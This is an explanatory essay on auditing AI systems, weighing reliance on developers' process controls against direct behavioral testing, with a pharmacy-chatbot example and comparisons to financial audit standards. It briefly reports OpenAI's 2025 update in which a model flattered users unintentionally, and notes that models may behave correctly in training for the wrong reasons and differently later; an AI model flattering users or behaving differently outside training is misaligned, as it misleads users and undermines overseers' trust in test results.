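# Auditing AI Systems: Relying on Development Controls or Testing Behavior Directly

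## What an AI audit has to establish, and two kinds of evidence for it

In an AI audit, an independent party gathers evidence about an AI system, or about the organisation that built it, and reports whether a stated claim or requirement holds. The practice takes much of its vocabulary from financial auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) points to a growing number of laws that call for such audits, including New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion.

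An auditor can examine how the developer made the system, including who approved what, which data went into training, and which tests were run before release. An auditor can also test the system directly by giving it inputs and judging its outputs. Financial auditors have long faced a similar choice. Companies use controls, which are measures that prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. A financial auditor who finds that the controls work may check fewer individual payments. Some proposals for AI audits apply the same rule. Whether it works for AI systems depends in large part on how they come to behave as they do.

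### Claims, criteria and levels of assurance

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that answers questions from a pharmacy chain's customers, and claims that it gives unsafe medication advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 relevant conversations. This claim is specific enough to be false, which is the minimum an auditor needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a particular claim like this is true, and "evaluation" to mean the broader work of measuring the properties of a system or an organisation.

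Accountants have an international standard for audits of things other than past financial accounts, and its terms fit the example closely. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of that standard, separates the thing under examination (here, the assistant's advice) from the statement about it (the developer's figure). A misstatement is a difference between the figure and what a proper measurement would have produced. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, the claim would be a misstatement even if everyone at the company had acted in good faith, because the definition covers both unintentional and deliberate errors and omissions.

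An auditor judges against criteria, which under the standard must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Lam and colleagues add that the criteria must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. "Unsafe medication advice" does not meet that requirement without further definition. Suppose the assistant gives a correct dose but fails to tell a customer with alarming symptoms to see a doctor. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of real conversations in four countries, treats a missing referral as a separate risk and records it in 56 of 128 conversations classified by type of risk. It did not automatically count endorsing a home remedy as unsafe. A developer with a narrower definition could report a much lower rate for the same assistant, even if all its records were accurate.

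The word "conversations" needs the same care. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) tested eight language models on 500 scripted three-turn scenarios in which the user announces a plan to self-treat and then asks follow-up questions. An automated judge labelled the responses safe, leaky or unsafe, and two physicians independently labelled a subset of 400 conversations. Of the conversations that opened with a strictly safe response, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. An auditor who graded only the first response would have passed all of these. The scenarios concentrate on users who plan to treat themselves, so the rate does not carry over to ordinary customers. Before testing, the auditor of the pharmacy assistant therefore has to decide what counts as unsafe, how to classify "leaky" answers, which conversations are relevant, and whether one bad answer means that a long conversation fails.

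Independence is the part of the definition that current audits most often lack. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent if they have no contract with the audited company, or if the company pays them under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published audits of AI system integration, found that most had no external, independent auditor, and concluded that the audits it reviewed resembled evaluations more than formal audits.

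The auditor ends by giving an opinion at one of the accounting standard's two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces engagement risk, which is the risk of reaching the wrong conclusion when a claim is misstated, to an acceptably low level and then states that the developer's figure is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything turned up that suggests a material misstatement. Engagement risk is the counterpart of what financial auditors call audit risk, which they break into parts with a formula.

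The level of assurance describes how likely the auditor is to be wrong about a claim, such as that the assistant's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. It is separate from the failure rate itself, so an auditor could give limited assurance on a very demanding claim or reasonable assurance on a lax one.

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for AI, with four levels. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, works mostly through its programming interface, runs private test suites and interviews key staff. The next level takes at least months and adds samples of training and testing logs, records of governance decisions, and a repeat of some of the developer's own evaluations. The upper two levels aim to detect deliberate deception as well as honest error, but Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet feasible in January 2026. Because higher levels bring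 more of both kinds of evidence, the scale alone is not enough to determine how much of one could replace the other.

### How a model gets its behavior

In ordinary software, a programmer could write a rule that shows a bleeding warning when a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks about ibuprofen. An auditor could find that rule in the code and check it. The language model inside the pharmacy assistant contains no such line of code.

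The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build these models in stages. They first collect examples from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. In pre-training, they feed this data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between units are the model's weights. A language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, and when it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. After billions or trillions of examples, the network has learned grammar, many facts and some reasoning ability, along with the biases of its sources. In the pharmacy case, those sources would probably include drug leaflets, medical textbooks, and forum posts by people who doubled their dose and felt fine.

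The result, a base model, can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Further training narrows its behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Developers first train the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI uses several signals at once, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each affects how the model behaves. The developer chooses the signals but not the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update whose separate changes had each looked beneficial, but the updated model flattered users in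 ways that nobody at the company had intended.

Last, the developer builds a system around the model. The model receives a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before the customer's first message. Filters may block certain inputs or outputs, and the assistant may look things up in a database, such as the pharmacy's product list. This system can include ordinary programmed rules, such as a filter that blocks any message with a dose above the legal maximum. Brundage and colleagues warn that changing a filter threshold, or how a company routes queries among several models, can materially alter the risk even if the underlying model stays the same. The developer's claim about the pharmacy assistant therefore applies to only one configuration and can become outdated as soon as that configuration changes.

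Developers do write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) described its models' behaviors as "learned from a broad range of data, not programmed explicitly". OpenAI's staff could not predict every input, so they gave human reviewers guidelines with a few categories, the reviewers rated sample outputs, and the model generalised from the ratings to questions that no reviewer had seen. OpenAI now publishes a much longer document, the Model Spec, on how its models should act. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and gives four reasons why OpenAI's models depart from it. Training may lag behind the latest version, can accidentally teach something contrary to it, and cannot cover every situation that real users bring. A model may also give the right outputs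 in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes.

This limits what an auditor can learn from a written policy. If the developer of the pharmacy assistant has a rule that it must never recommend more than the dose on the label, the rule is good evidence of what the developer intended. It may have influenced the training examples, the ratings and the system prompt. But the answer a customer gets comes from the weights and the configuration, and an auditor cannot read that answer off either one the way an accountant reads an entry in a ledger.

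### What each kind of evidence would look like

Process evidence concerns how a developer built and governed a system. Behavioral testing means giving the system inputs and judging its outputs or actions. Reading a sample of real conversations also counts as behavioral testing, although customers supply the inputs. For the medication claim, an auditor might collect the following.

| Point to establish | Process evidence | Behavioral evidence |
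|---|---|---|
| Training steered the model away from unsafe advice | Filtering rules for medical text; guidelines for the people who rated answers; the list of reward signals | Pharmacists' grades of the assistant's answers on doses, drug interactions and pregnancy |
| The surrounding system stops what the model gets wrong | Records of prompt and filter settings, with approvals for each change | The same conversations with the filter on and with it off |
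| Safe advice lasts through a long exchange | A test plan that includes follow-up questions | Scripted customers who push back or announce that they will treat themselves |
| The developer checked before release | Test reports, the pass mark, the sign-off and any exceptions to it | The auditor's own repeat of a sample of those tests |
| The rate holds after launch | Complaint logs, incident reports, the monitoring procedure | Expert grades of a random sample of real conversations |

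The developer's own test results have features of both kinds of evidence. They record the system's behavior, but the developer has an interest in the outcome, and it chose the questions, ran the tests and wrote up the scores. Until the auditor repeats some of the tests, the results are best treated as process evidence of the fact that the developer tested and what it reported.

Where a developer has built on another company's model, as makers of customer service chatbots often do, that company holds much of the process evidence about data and pre-training. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the downstream firm would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too. Behavioral testing is less affected, since the auditor can test the finished assistant regardless of who trained it, but the tests may not resemble actual use. The *International AI Safety Report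 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in the world or what risks it poses there.

Published studies illustrate what behavioral evidence on medical advice looks like in practice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of a tool that advises clinicians in African primary care, evaluators found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%, and called 37 of them major safety concerns. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* reports that 28 of 300 answers to questions about diabetic nerve pain were unsafe or potentially unsafe. Neither rate transfers to the pharmacy assistant, which has different users and a different system around it. The studies used nearly 1,500 and 300 answers respectively, and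 each answer had to be judged individually. Samples of that size are adequate for failures that occur in about one answer in twelve, but small for testing a claim that at most 1 in 1,000 fail. An assistant that failed 3 times in 1,000, three times the claimed maximum, would still complete 300 independent test conversations without a failure about 40% of the time.

### The question

Behavioral testing of rare failures is therefore slow and expensive, and the developer may already hold many records about its filters, training and release decisions. If this process evidence is good, may an auditor reduce the number or depth of behavioral tests? The number is how many conversations the auditor runs. The depth is how searching they are, which includes whether they go on for several turns, whether testers try to provoke a failure, and whether a pharmacist or an automated judge grades them.

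Process evidence can be useful even when it doesn't replace any tests. An auditor can use it to choose what to test, such as drug interactions that the developer's own test plan left out. It can also help an auditor decide how far to believe the developer's other documents, which is the main use that Brundage and colleagues find for information about governance. The dispute is over whether strong controls justify running fewer tests, such as 500 conversations when the claim would otherwise require 5,000.

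Lam and colleagues describe two approaches to an audit, which an auditor may also mix. In direct assessment, the auditor examines the system. In indirect verification, the audited company assesses the system and the auditor judges the quality of that work. Their own procedures follow indirect verification. The wider debate has produced three positions along similar lines. On the process-centred view, the auditor's conclusion may rest mainly on evidence of how the developer built, checked and governed the system. On the outcome-centred view, it has to rest mainly on what the system does or the effects of its behavior, however good the developer's records are. Those who take a combined position use both kinds of evidence and let strong process evidence reduce behavioral testing only under stated conditions.

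## Why financial auditors may test less when controls work

Financial auditors follow written standards on when strong controls justify less testing. In many countries these are the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes and national regulators adopt. ISA 330 covers how an auditor responds to risk. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes the British edition as *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022). In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow a close equivalent, *AS 2301*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

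For example, suppose the pharmacy chain whose customers use the assistant records 40,000 supplier invoices a year, and its auditor wants to know whether the cost of purchases in the annual accounts is right.

### From the figure to the control

Any figure in the accounts rests on several claims, called assertions. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls together with its accounts, groups them under five headings, including occurrence (the purchases took place), completeness (none is missing) and valuation (the amounts are right). The auditor starts by asking "what could go wrong?" for each account. A supplier might bill for 500 boxes of gloves when 450 arrived, or charge more than the agreed price. Someone might enter the same invoice twice. At this stage the auditor disregards the chain's controls, because an assertion is relevant if it could be materially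 wrong without them.

Under ISA 315, the companion standard on risk assessment, the auditor then assesses inherent risk, the chance that an error arises, and control risk, the chance that the company's controls miss it. US auditors do the same under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, and in both systems auditors choose their tests based on this assessment.

To find the relevant control, the auditor usually does a walkthrough, which means following one purchase from the order to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them along the way. At the pharmacy chain, the auditor finds a control called a three-way match. When an invoice arrives, the accounting software compares it with the purchase order, which shows what the chain asked for and at what price, and with the receipt that the warehouse entered when the goods came in. If the three agree, the software records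 the invoice and releases the payment. Otherwise, it blocks the invoice until a clerk resolves the difference.

The match would catch the missing 50 boxes and the inflated price, but not an invoice that never reached the accounts department, because the comparison starts only when an invoice arrives. For the completeness assertion, the auditor needs to rely on a different control or test directly, for example by checking whether payments made after the year end belong to the earlier year. The auditor therefore has to justify reliance separately for each assertion, and a general impression that the chain is well run is not enough.

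The auditor next evaluates the control's design by asking whether the match would prevent or catch a material error if competent staff with the proper authority ran it as prescribed. The walkthrough usually gives enough evidence to answer. A match that let through any difference below 20% would fail on design, even if the software applied that rule correctly every time. So would a match in which one employee could create the order, record the receipt and enter the invoice. Under ISA 330, the auditor tests whether a control operates effectively only if its design passes this evaluation.

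### Testing the control over the year

A well-designed control can still fail in use. In a busy December, the clerk might release blocked invoices without looking at them. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the control worked throughout the period of reliance, and the more the auditor relies on the control, the stronger that evidence must be. The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking staff is never enough on its own. At the pharmacy chain, the auditor might take 25 blocked invoices spread over the year, read the record of how the clerk resolved each one, and repeat the comparison.

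Some lapses in controls are normal, because staff leave and workloads rise. When auditors find one, ISA 330 requires them to ask what happened and what the consequences might be. They then decide whether their tests still justify relying on the control, whether to test it further, or whether to test the figures instead.

Neither set of standards allows an auditor to infer that a control works because the figures contain no errors. If an auditor checks 60 invoices and all are right, the match may be working, or the suppliers may bill accurately. A material error that the auditor finds, however, is a strong sign of a serious weakness in the controls. An auditor can use the same invoice to test both the control and the figures, by checking that it passed through the match and that its amount is correct, but has to evaluate the two results separately.

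The auditor uses this evidence to assess control risk. The assessment stays at the maximum unless tests of controls justify a lower one, which the auditor may choose not to seek. According to ISA 330, relying mainly on substantive tests may be more efficient in very small companies with few controls.

A lower control risk lets the auditor change the nature, timing or extent of those tests. Nature means the purpose and type of test, such as writing to a supplier to confirm a balance instead of reading the chain's copy of an invoice. Timing is when the test happens. With good controls, the auditor might test in October and do lighter work on the remaining months. Extent is the quantity of testing, such as the number of invoices in the sample. ISA 330 treats nature as the most important of the three in responding to risk, although the reduction in work from relying on controls is easiest to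 see in extent.

### The audit risk formula

Auditors often express this trade as a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

An auditor misses an error only if the error arises, the controls miss it and the auditor's own tests miss it, so the risk of a missed error is the product of these three chances. The auditor can assess the first two but can change only the third, called detection risk, by doing more or better testing. The European Commission's rules for audits of large online platforms use the same three components.

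Suppose the pharmacy chain's auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. The auditor sets inherent risk at 100%, giving no credit for the possibility that suppliers bill correctly. After testing the match, the auditor sets control risk at 30%, meaning that the match and the clerks would miss about three in ten material errors. The allowed detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.30), or about 17%. If the auditor did not rely on the match, control risk would be 100% and detection risk could be at most 5%.

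To turn these percentages into a number of invoices, suppose that all the invoices are about the same size, that the accounts would be materially wrong if 3% of the invoices were wrong, and that the auditor accepts the figure only if every invoice in a random sample is right. The sample must be large enough that, if 3% of the invoices were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in it would be no higher than the detection risk.

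| Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Invoices to check |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no reliance) | 5% | 99 |
| 50% | 10% | 76 |
| 30% | 17% | 59 |
| 10% | 50% | 23 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 |

Audit firms use more elaborate sampling methods, but the pattern is the same. Reliance at 30% lets the auditor check 40 fewer invoices, which is worthwhile only if testing the match takes less work than checking those 40. It probably does for the automated part, since a few cases show how the software treats each kind of mismatch. For a check that clerks do by hand, the auditor may need to re-perform it on so many cases that relying on it saves no work.

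Any mistake in the 30% estimate makes the calculated audit risk wrong too. If the match and the clerks actually miss 60% of errors, the audit risk with 59 invoices is about 10%, twice the target. Finding no errors in the sample would not reveal the mistake.

### Criticisms of the formula

Accounting researchers have objected to the formula since at least the 1980s. Cushing and Loebbecke (1983), in *Analytical Approaches to Audit Risk*, questioned the assumption that its components are independent. In the pharmacy chain, a staff shortage could easily raise both inherent risk and control risk. Suppose that in nine ordinary months, a month's purchases have a 20% chance of containing a material error, and the match would miss it 10% of the time. In three months of staff shortage, the chance of an error is 80% and the chance of a miss is 70%. Averaged over the year, inherent risk is 35% and control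 risk is 25%, which gives a product of just under 9%. The true chance that a month contains an error the controls missed is 15.5%, because most of the errors arise in the months when the controls are weakest.

The formula still holds if control risk means the chance that the control misses an error *given that one has arisen*, which is 44% in this example. But an auditor who spreads control tests evenly over the year measures how the control performs in an average month, and so gets a figure closer to 25%.

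Kinney's (1989) *Achieved Audit Risk and the Audit Outcome Space* examines the risk an audit achieves, as distinct from the risk it plans for. The formula gives the chance, before the audit begins, that the accounts are wrong and the auditor will miss it. Someone reading a clean opinion wants to know how likely the accounts are to be wrong now that the auditor has found nothing. In the invoice example, the accounts are wrong and pass in 5% of cases and are right in 70%. If the auditor always accepts correct accounts, 75% of cases end in a clean opinion, and 6.7% of those opinions are mistaken. The gap between this figure and the formula's 5% grows as inherent and control risk rise. If both were actually 100%, every clean opinion would be mistaken because all accounts would be wrong, but the formula would still give 5%.

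In practice, an auditor who sets a component at 100% means only that the auditor is not relying on it to reduce the overall risk. Many auditors use the formula for planning and describe the risks as low or high, without numbers. When the formula is used this way, 5% is a target for deciding how much work to do and a poor estimate of how often clean opinions are wrong. Standard-setters have kept the model despite the criticisms. When the IAASB consulted on a revision of ISA 315, its explanatory memorandum called the audit risk model "fundamentally sound", and ICAS, the Scottish institute of chartered accountants, referred to that statement in its reply.

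### Electronic records and unchanged software

In the cases so far, testing controls has been an optional way to save work. It is required when substantive tests cannot provide enough evidence by themselves. The FRC's ISA 330 gives the example of a company that does business through IT and keeps no record of transactions outside the system. If the pharmacy chain sold through an app and recorded sales only in the app's database, an auditor who sampled those entries would be checking the database against itself and could not detect sales that the software had dropped or altered. The auditor would therefore have to test the controls over entering and changing the data. The PCAOB gives another example, accounting estimates from complex models, for which it may be impossible to design substantive tests that are sufficient alone.

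Auditors may also need to test automated controls less. A clerk's care can vary from day to day, but a program that correctly blocks a mismatched invoice will keep doing so until someone changes the program or its data. ISA 330 therefore accepts that an auditor may not need to test an automated control more often merely because it runs more often. The PCAOB goes further in AS 2201 with a strategy called benchmarking, in which the auditor tests the control once to set a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating those tests if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective. The auditor must continue to test those general controls and verify that the automated control itself has not changed.

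A control can also depend on files and tables outside its own code, so an auditor verifying that it has not changed has to check those too. An automated interest calculation, for example, can go wrong if someone alters the table of rates. For the three-way match, the auditor would need to check the tolerance setting and the price list as well as the program. Benchmarking works best for purchased software that the vendor does not let customers modify, and the auditor has to set a new baseline after some time.

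For controls in general, ISA 330 lets an auditor use evidence from an earlier audit if the control has not changed. The auditor must still test each such control at least once every three audits, and must test some of them every year. If a control addresses a significant risk, the auditor must test it in the current year.

### Limits on reliance

The standards now in force do not let the auditor check no invoices, although the formula would allow it in the last row of the table. Paragraph 18 of the FRC's ISA 330 requires the auditor to perform substantive tests on every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, regardless of the assessed risk. The PCAOB sets a similar minimum for each relevant assertion of each significant account. Even an American auditor who has tested a company's controls to give a separate opinion on them must test the figures.

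ISA 330 gives two reasons for this minimum. The auditor's risk assessment is a matter of judgement and may miss something, and controls have inherent limits, including that managers can override them. The PCAOB also lists lapses in judgement, human failures and collusion among these limits. For example, a clerk might release a blocked invoice by mistake, or a finance director might bypass the match by ordering an entry straight into the ledger. A warehouse worker and a supplier might record deliveries that never came. The order, receipt and invoice would then agree, and an auditor could re-perform the match on every invoice without noticing the fraud. No amount of control testing can therefore reduce control risk to zero.

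Significant risks, which the auditor judges to need special attention, call for more testing. The PCAOB treats every fraud risk as significant. Paragraph 21 of ISA 330 requires substantive tests aimed specifically at each significant risk, and these must include checks of individual items if the auditor does not rely on controls for that risk. The US standard requires such checks whether or not the auditor relies on controls. It also requires auditors to examine ledger entries, review estimates for bias and ask whether unusual transactions had a business purpose, in order to find signs that managers overrode controls. The auditor should also vary the tests from year to year to make the audit harder to anticipate, for example by picking items too small to attract attention or by arriving unannounced.

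### The proposed revision of ISA 330

The IAASB has proposed to remove paragraph 18. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the board unanimously approved drafts of a revised ISA 330 and two related standards in June 2026. IAASB (2026) published them on August 5 and asked for comments by December 15. According to a summary by the Australian standard-setter, AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would no longer have to perform substantive tests on every material item regardless of risk. They could respond to a risk with tests of controls alone, but only if the inherent risk is not at the higher end of the scale, the risk is not a significant one, and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level. They would also have to evaluate at the end whether the evidence from all the tests is sufficient and appropriate for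 the risks.

According to *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), the IAASB wants to reinforce the more robust risk assessment that auditors now carry out under the revised ISA 315. The XRB expects that auditors may have to document more of their judgements, particularly when they conclude that control tests suffice or when they skip substantive tests on a material item because they found no risk in it.

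This reasoning addresses only one of the two justifications for paragraph 18. Better risk assessment makes an auditor less likely to overlook a risk, but it does not stop two employees from colluding or a director from overriding a control. Protection against collusion and override would have to come from the rule against using control tests alone for significant and higher-risk assertions, and that rule works only if the auditor has categorized each assertion correctly.

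The change would probably first apply to accounting periods that begin around the middle of 2029. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the fourth quarter of 2027 for final standards, and the AUASB expects them to apply to periods that begin about 18 months after approval. The American rule is separate and would not change. As of 2026, financial auditing offers a precedent for reducing direct tests when controls are strong, but no general permission to drop them for anything material.

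### Conditions for sound reliance

The rules above imply the conditions under which an auditor can soundly rely on a control, though no single standard lists them all. The three-way match meets five such conditions: it acts on every transaction, the auditor knows how it leads to a correct figure, its operation leaves a record, someone can check the figure independently, and the control stays stable between tests.

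The match checks every invoice before it reaches the ledger, so a test of how it treats one kind of mismatch is informative about thousands of invoices. Much of what companies also call controls does not act on every transaction. A code of ethics or an active audit committee, for example, may make errors less likely across the whole company. The PCAOB describes the effect of some such measures as important but indirect. They may change how much an auditor tests other controls, but many are not precise enough to address the risk in a particular figure.

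The auditor can also explain why the match works. If the chain pays the agreed price for the quantity that arrived, the recorded cost is right. Because the control bears so directly on the figure, the auditor can predict which errors the match will catch and which it will miss, such as an invoice that never arrived. Without such an explanation, the auditor could not judge the control's design. A company could perform a check on time all year and pass every test of operation, even if the check had no effect on the accounts.

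Auditors need records because they were not there when the control operated. The software logs each invoice it passed or blocked and the name of whoever released it, so the auditor can select cases from any month and repeat the check. The PCAOB accepts that documentary evidence may not exist for something like management's philosophy, which leaves the auditor with weaker methods such as asking questions and observing.

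The auditor has to be able to check the figure without relying on the control, for example by writing to the supplier to confirm what the chain owes or by counting the boxes in the warehouse. If these checks find errors that the match should have stopped, the auditor learns that a control risk of 30% was too optimistic and has to reassess the control and extend the testing. If nobody could establish the correct amount, a control that failed often could keep its good rating indefinitely.

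A test in March can count as evidence about September if the control is stable. If the chain replaced its match halfway through the year with a substantially different one, the auditor would have to consider each version separately. Even an unchanged control can stop working when its inputs change. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts. The control is no longer effective once the company begins to post credits to the account.

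## The case for relying on development processes

The developer of the pharmacy assistant might release a new version every few weeks. An auditor who spent two months testing the spring version would have evidence about a product that customers no longer use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer's procedures usually change more slowly. Suppose the developer screens medical text before each training run, has pharmacists grade the same difficult conversations for every version, and holds back any version that falls below a pass mark. An auditor who confirms that these procedures work learns something about the next version as well as the current one.

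Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, draw on a real audit to argue for relying on development processes. They call process audits forward-looking because the auditor and developer work together on procedures that will shape future systems, instead of judging a system after the fact.

Process audits also require less access to trade secrets than code reviews do. A developer that would never give outsiders its training data may still let them read release meeting minutes and internal test reports. This advantage shrinks as the auditor seeks stronger evidence. For example, someone has to look at the data to confirm that a filter removed the forum posts it was meant to remove.

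Testing only the product cannot reveal some failures. The assistant could give flawless answers while an intruder copied its weights. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to use both kinds of evidence, argue that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. They conclude that model evaluations alone cannot support every safety and security claim. For example, if a developer claims that it would cancel a launch after bad test results, auditors could not verify this by talking to the assistant, but they might be able to by checking records of past launch decisions.

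Auditors can rely on development processes and still accept that a model learns its behavior from data. A good development process includes behavioral testing, and the developer has more time, access and knowledge of the model than an outsider. In the strongest version of the process-centred view, the auditor's job is to make sure that the developer tests well, reports the results honestly and acts on them.

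### Management-based regulation

The general argument comes from the study of regulation. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing an output, and ask at which stage a regulator should intervene. If firms are similar, the regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a smokestack filter. If the regulator can measure the output, it can set a limit and let the firm choose how to meet it. Where firms differ and their output is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer argue for requiring each firm to study its own hazards, choose ways to control them and keep records for inspection.

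Food safety is one of their examples. Under a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a food plant identifies the steps at which contamination could enter or survive, sets a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records whether it met it. An inspector can then check the plan and the temperature logs instead of trying to find a few contaminated packages among thousands.

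Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the approach to AI in *Leashes, Not Guardrails*. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails. A hiring filter, a tumour detector and a pharmacy chatbot, for instance, have few hazards in common that a single technical rule could address. Coglianese and Crum prefer requirements that work like a dog's leash, with room to move but a person holding the other end.

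The most severe risks are the hardest to measure. Illinois's new law on the most capable models concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Auditors can't estimate how often such disasters happen by sampling them, as they can with invoice errors. They can instead test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model gives useful help with a weapon, but these tests don't show how often anyone would use those capabilities to cause harm. Evidence that a company looks for dangers and responds to them may therefore be among the best available for these risks.

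Coglianese and Lazer's criteria for regulating management give much less support to relying on process for the claim about medication advice than for catastrophic risk. Pharmacists can grade the assistant's answers, though slowly, so the output is measurable.

Coglianese and Lazer's example of food safety involves well-understood links between process and result, which AI development mostly lacks. Scientists know how long a given temperature takes to kill a given bacterium, so a temperature log is strong evidence of whether the meat is safe. Even so, the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rule for meat and poultry combined hazard plans with microbial tests of the product. Coglianese and Lazer also acknowledge that it can be unclear what counts as good management, and an auditor who judges a developer's process without a settled standard faces the same problem.

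### The AstraZeneca audit

Mökander and Floridi's case study describes an audit that examined only processes. AstraZeneca, a pharmaceutical company with more than 76,000 employees, uses AI to search for drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of side effects. In November 2020 it published principles for its use of data and AI, including fairness, explainability, security and human oversight. It then wrote a compliance document that made each principle more concrete, created an online playbook for staff, and set up a board to review high-risk uses. It also commissioned an outside audit, which a large professional services firm carried out in the last quarter of 2021. The study does not name the firm because of a confidentiality agreement.

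The researchers observed the company for 12 months as it prepared for the audit, underwent it and evaluated the results. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which the two authors disclose and discuss as a possible source of bias.

The auditors reviewed governance across the company and examined selected AI projects in depth. In both parts, they asked whether the company's procedures were sound and complete, and whether its units followed them. They interviewed key decision-makers and reviewed a sample of documents, but did not review source code, data sets or model outputs, even for the selected projects. One employee, surprised that the questions dealt with assumptions and documentation, told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI".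 The audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 person-hours, although Mökander and Floridi describe it as relatively light-touch.

The study found several problems that tests of a single model would have missed. Research staff thought of risk mainly as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. Some parts of the company did not know about the compliance document even during the audit. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see how outside suppliers had trained the systems they provided. One employee had tried and failed to get a partner's training data.

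The audit also changed what people did. Managers talked to their teams about the principles because they knew auditors were coming, and business areas set up procedures so they could demonstrate compliance. The auditors avoided yes-or-no checklists. According to Mökander and Floridi, the audit was most useful when the auditors and the company's experts debated how to measure properties such as fairness.

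The evidence was thin by the standards of financial auditing. The auditors asked questions and read documents, but they did not repeat any technical tests, such as a project team's check for fairness. They also had no full list of the company's AI systems to sample from, because AstraZeneca had defined the scope of its rules through examples rather than an inventory. They depended on the business to choose the projects for close review, which made the sample a poor guide to the company's other projects.

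Mökander and Floridi conclude that process audits are well suited to verifying claims about a developer's quality management and to finding and reducing risks during development. They also conclude that audits without technical elements are "fundamentally unable to produce verifiable claims" about the effects that autonomous, self-learning systems may have over time. This second conclusion is more credible because they defend process audits. It concerns systems that keep changing in use, but the same problem applies to models with fixed weights, because auditors who have seen no outputs cannot confirm a failure rate for either.

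The case study also does not show whether the audit improved AstraZeneca's AI systems, because Mökander and Floridi set out to describe the difficulties of carrying out such an audit and did not measure its effects.

### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, gives companies a formal way to have their AI processes audited. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures for governing the AI an organisation develops or uses. The organisation defines the scope of its system, assesses risks and effects on people, and compares its measures with the 38 controls in an annex, justifying any it leaves out. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds.

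A certification body normally audits in two stages, first reviewing the documents and the organisation's readiness, then checking whether the management system works in practice. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

One of the listed controls calls for documented measures to verify and validate AI systems, along with criteria for using those measures, but the standard sets no pass mark for the results. Suppose one AI pharmacy assistant gives unsafe advice in 1 conversation in 1,000 and a competitor's does so in 1 in 50. Both developers could be certified if each had assessed its risks, chosen its criteria, run its tests and kept proper records, though an auditor might well question the second developer's criteria.

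### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a related approach to systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers use to screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Under Annex VI, called internal control, the provider does the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. Most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, follow this route.

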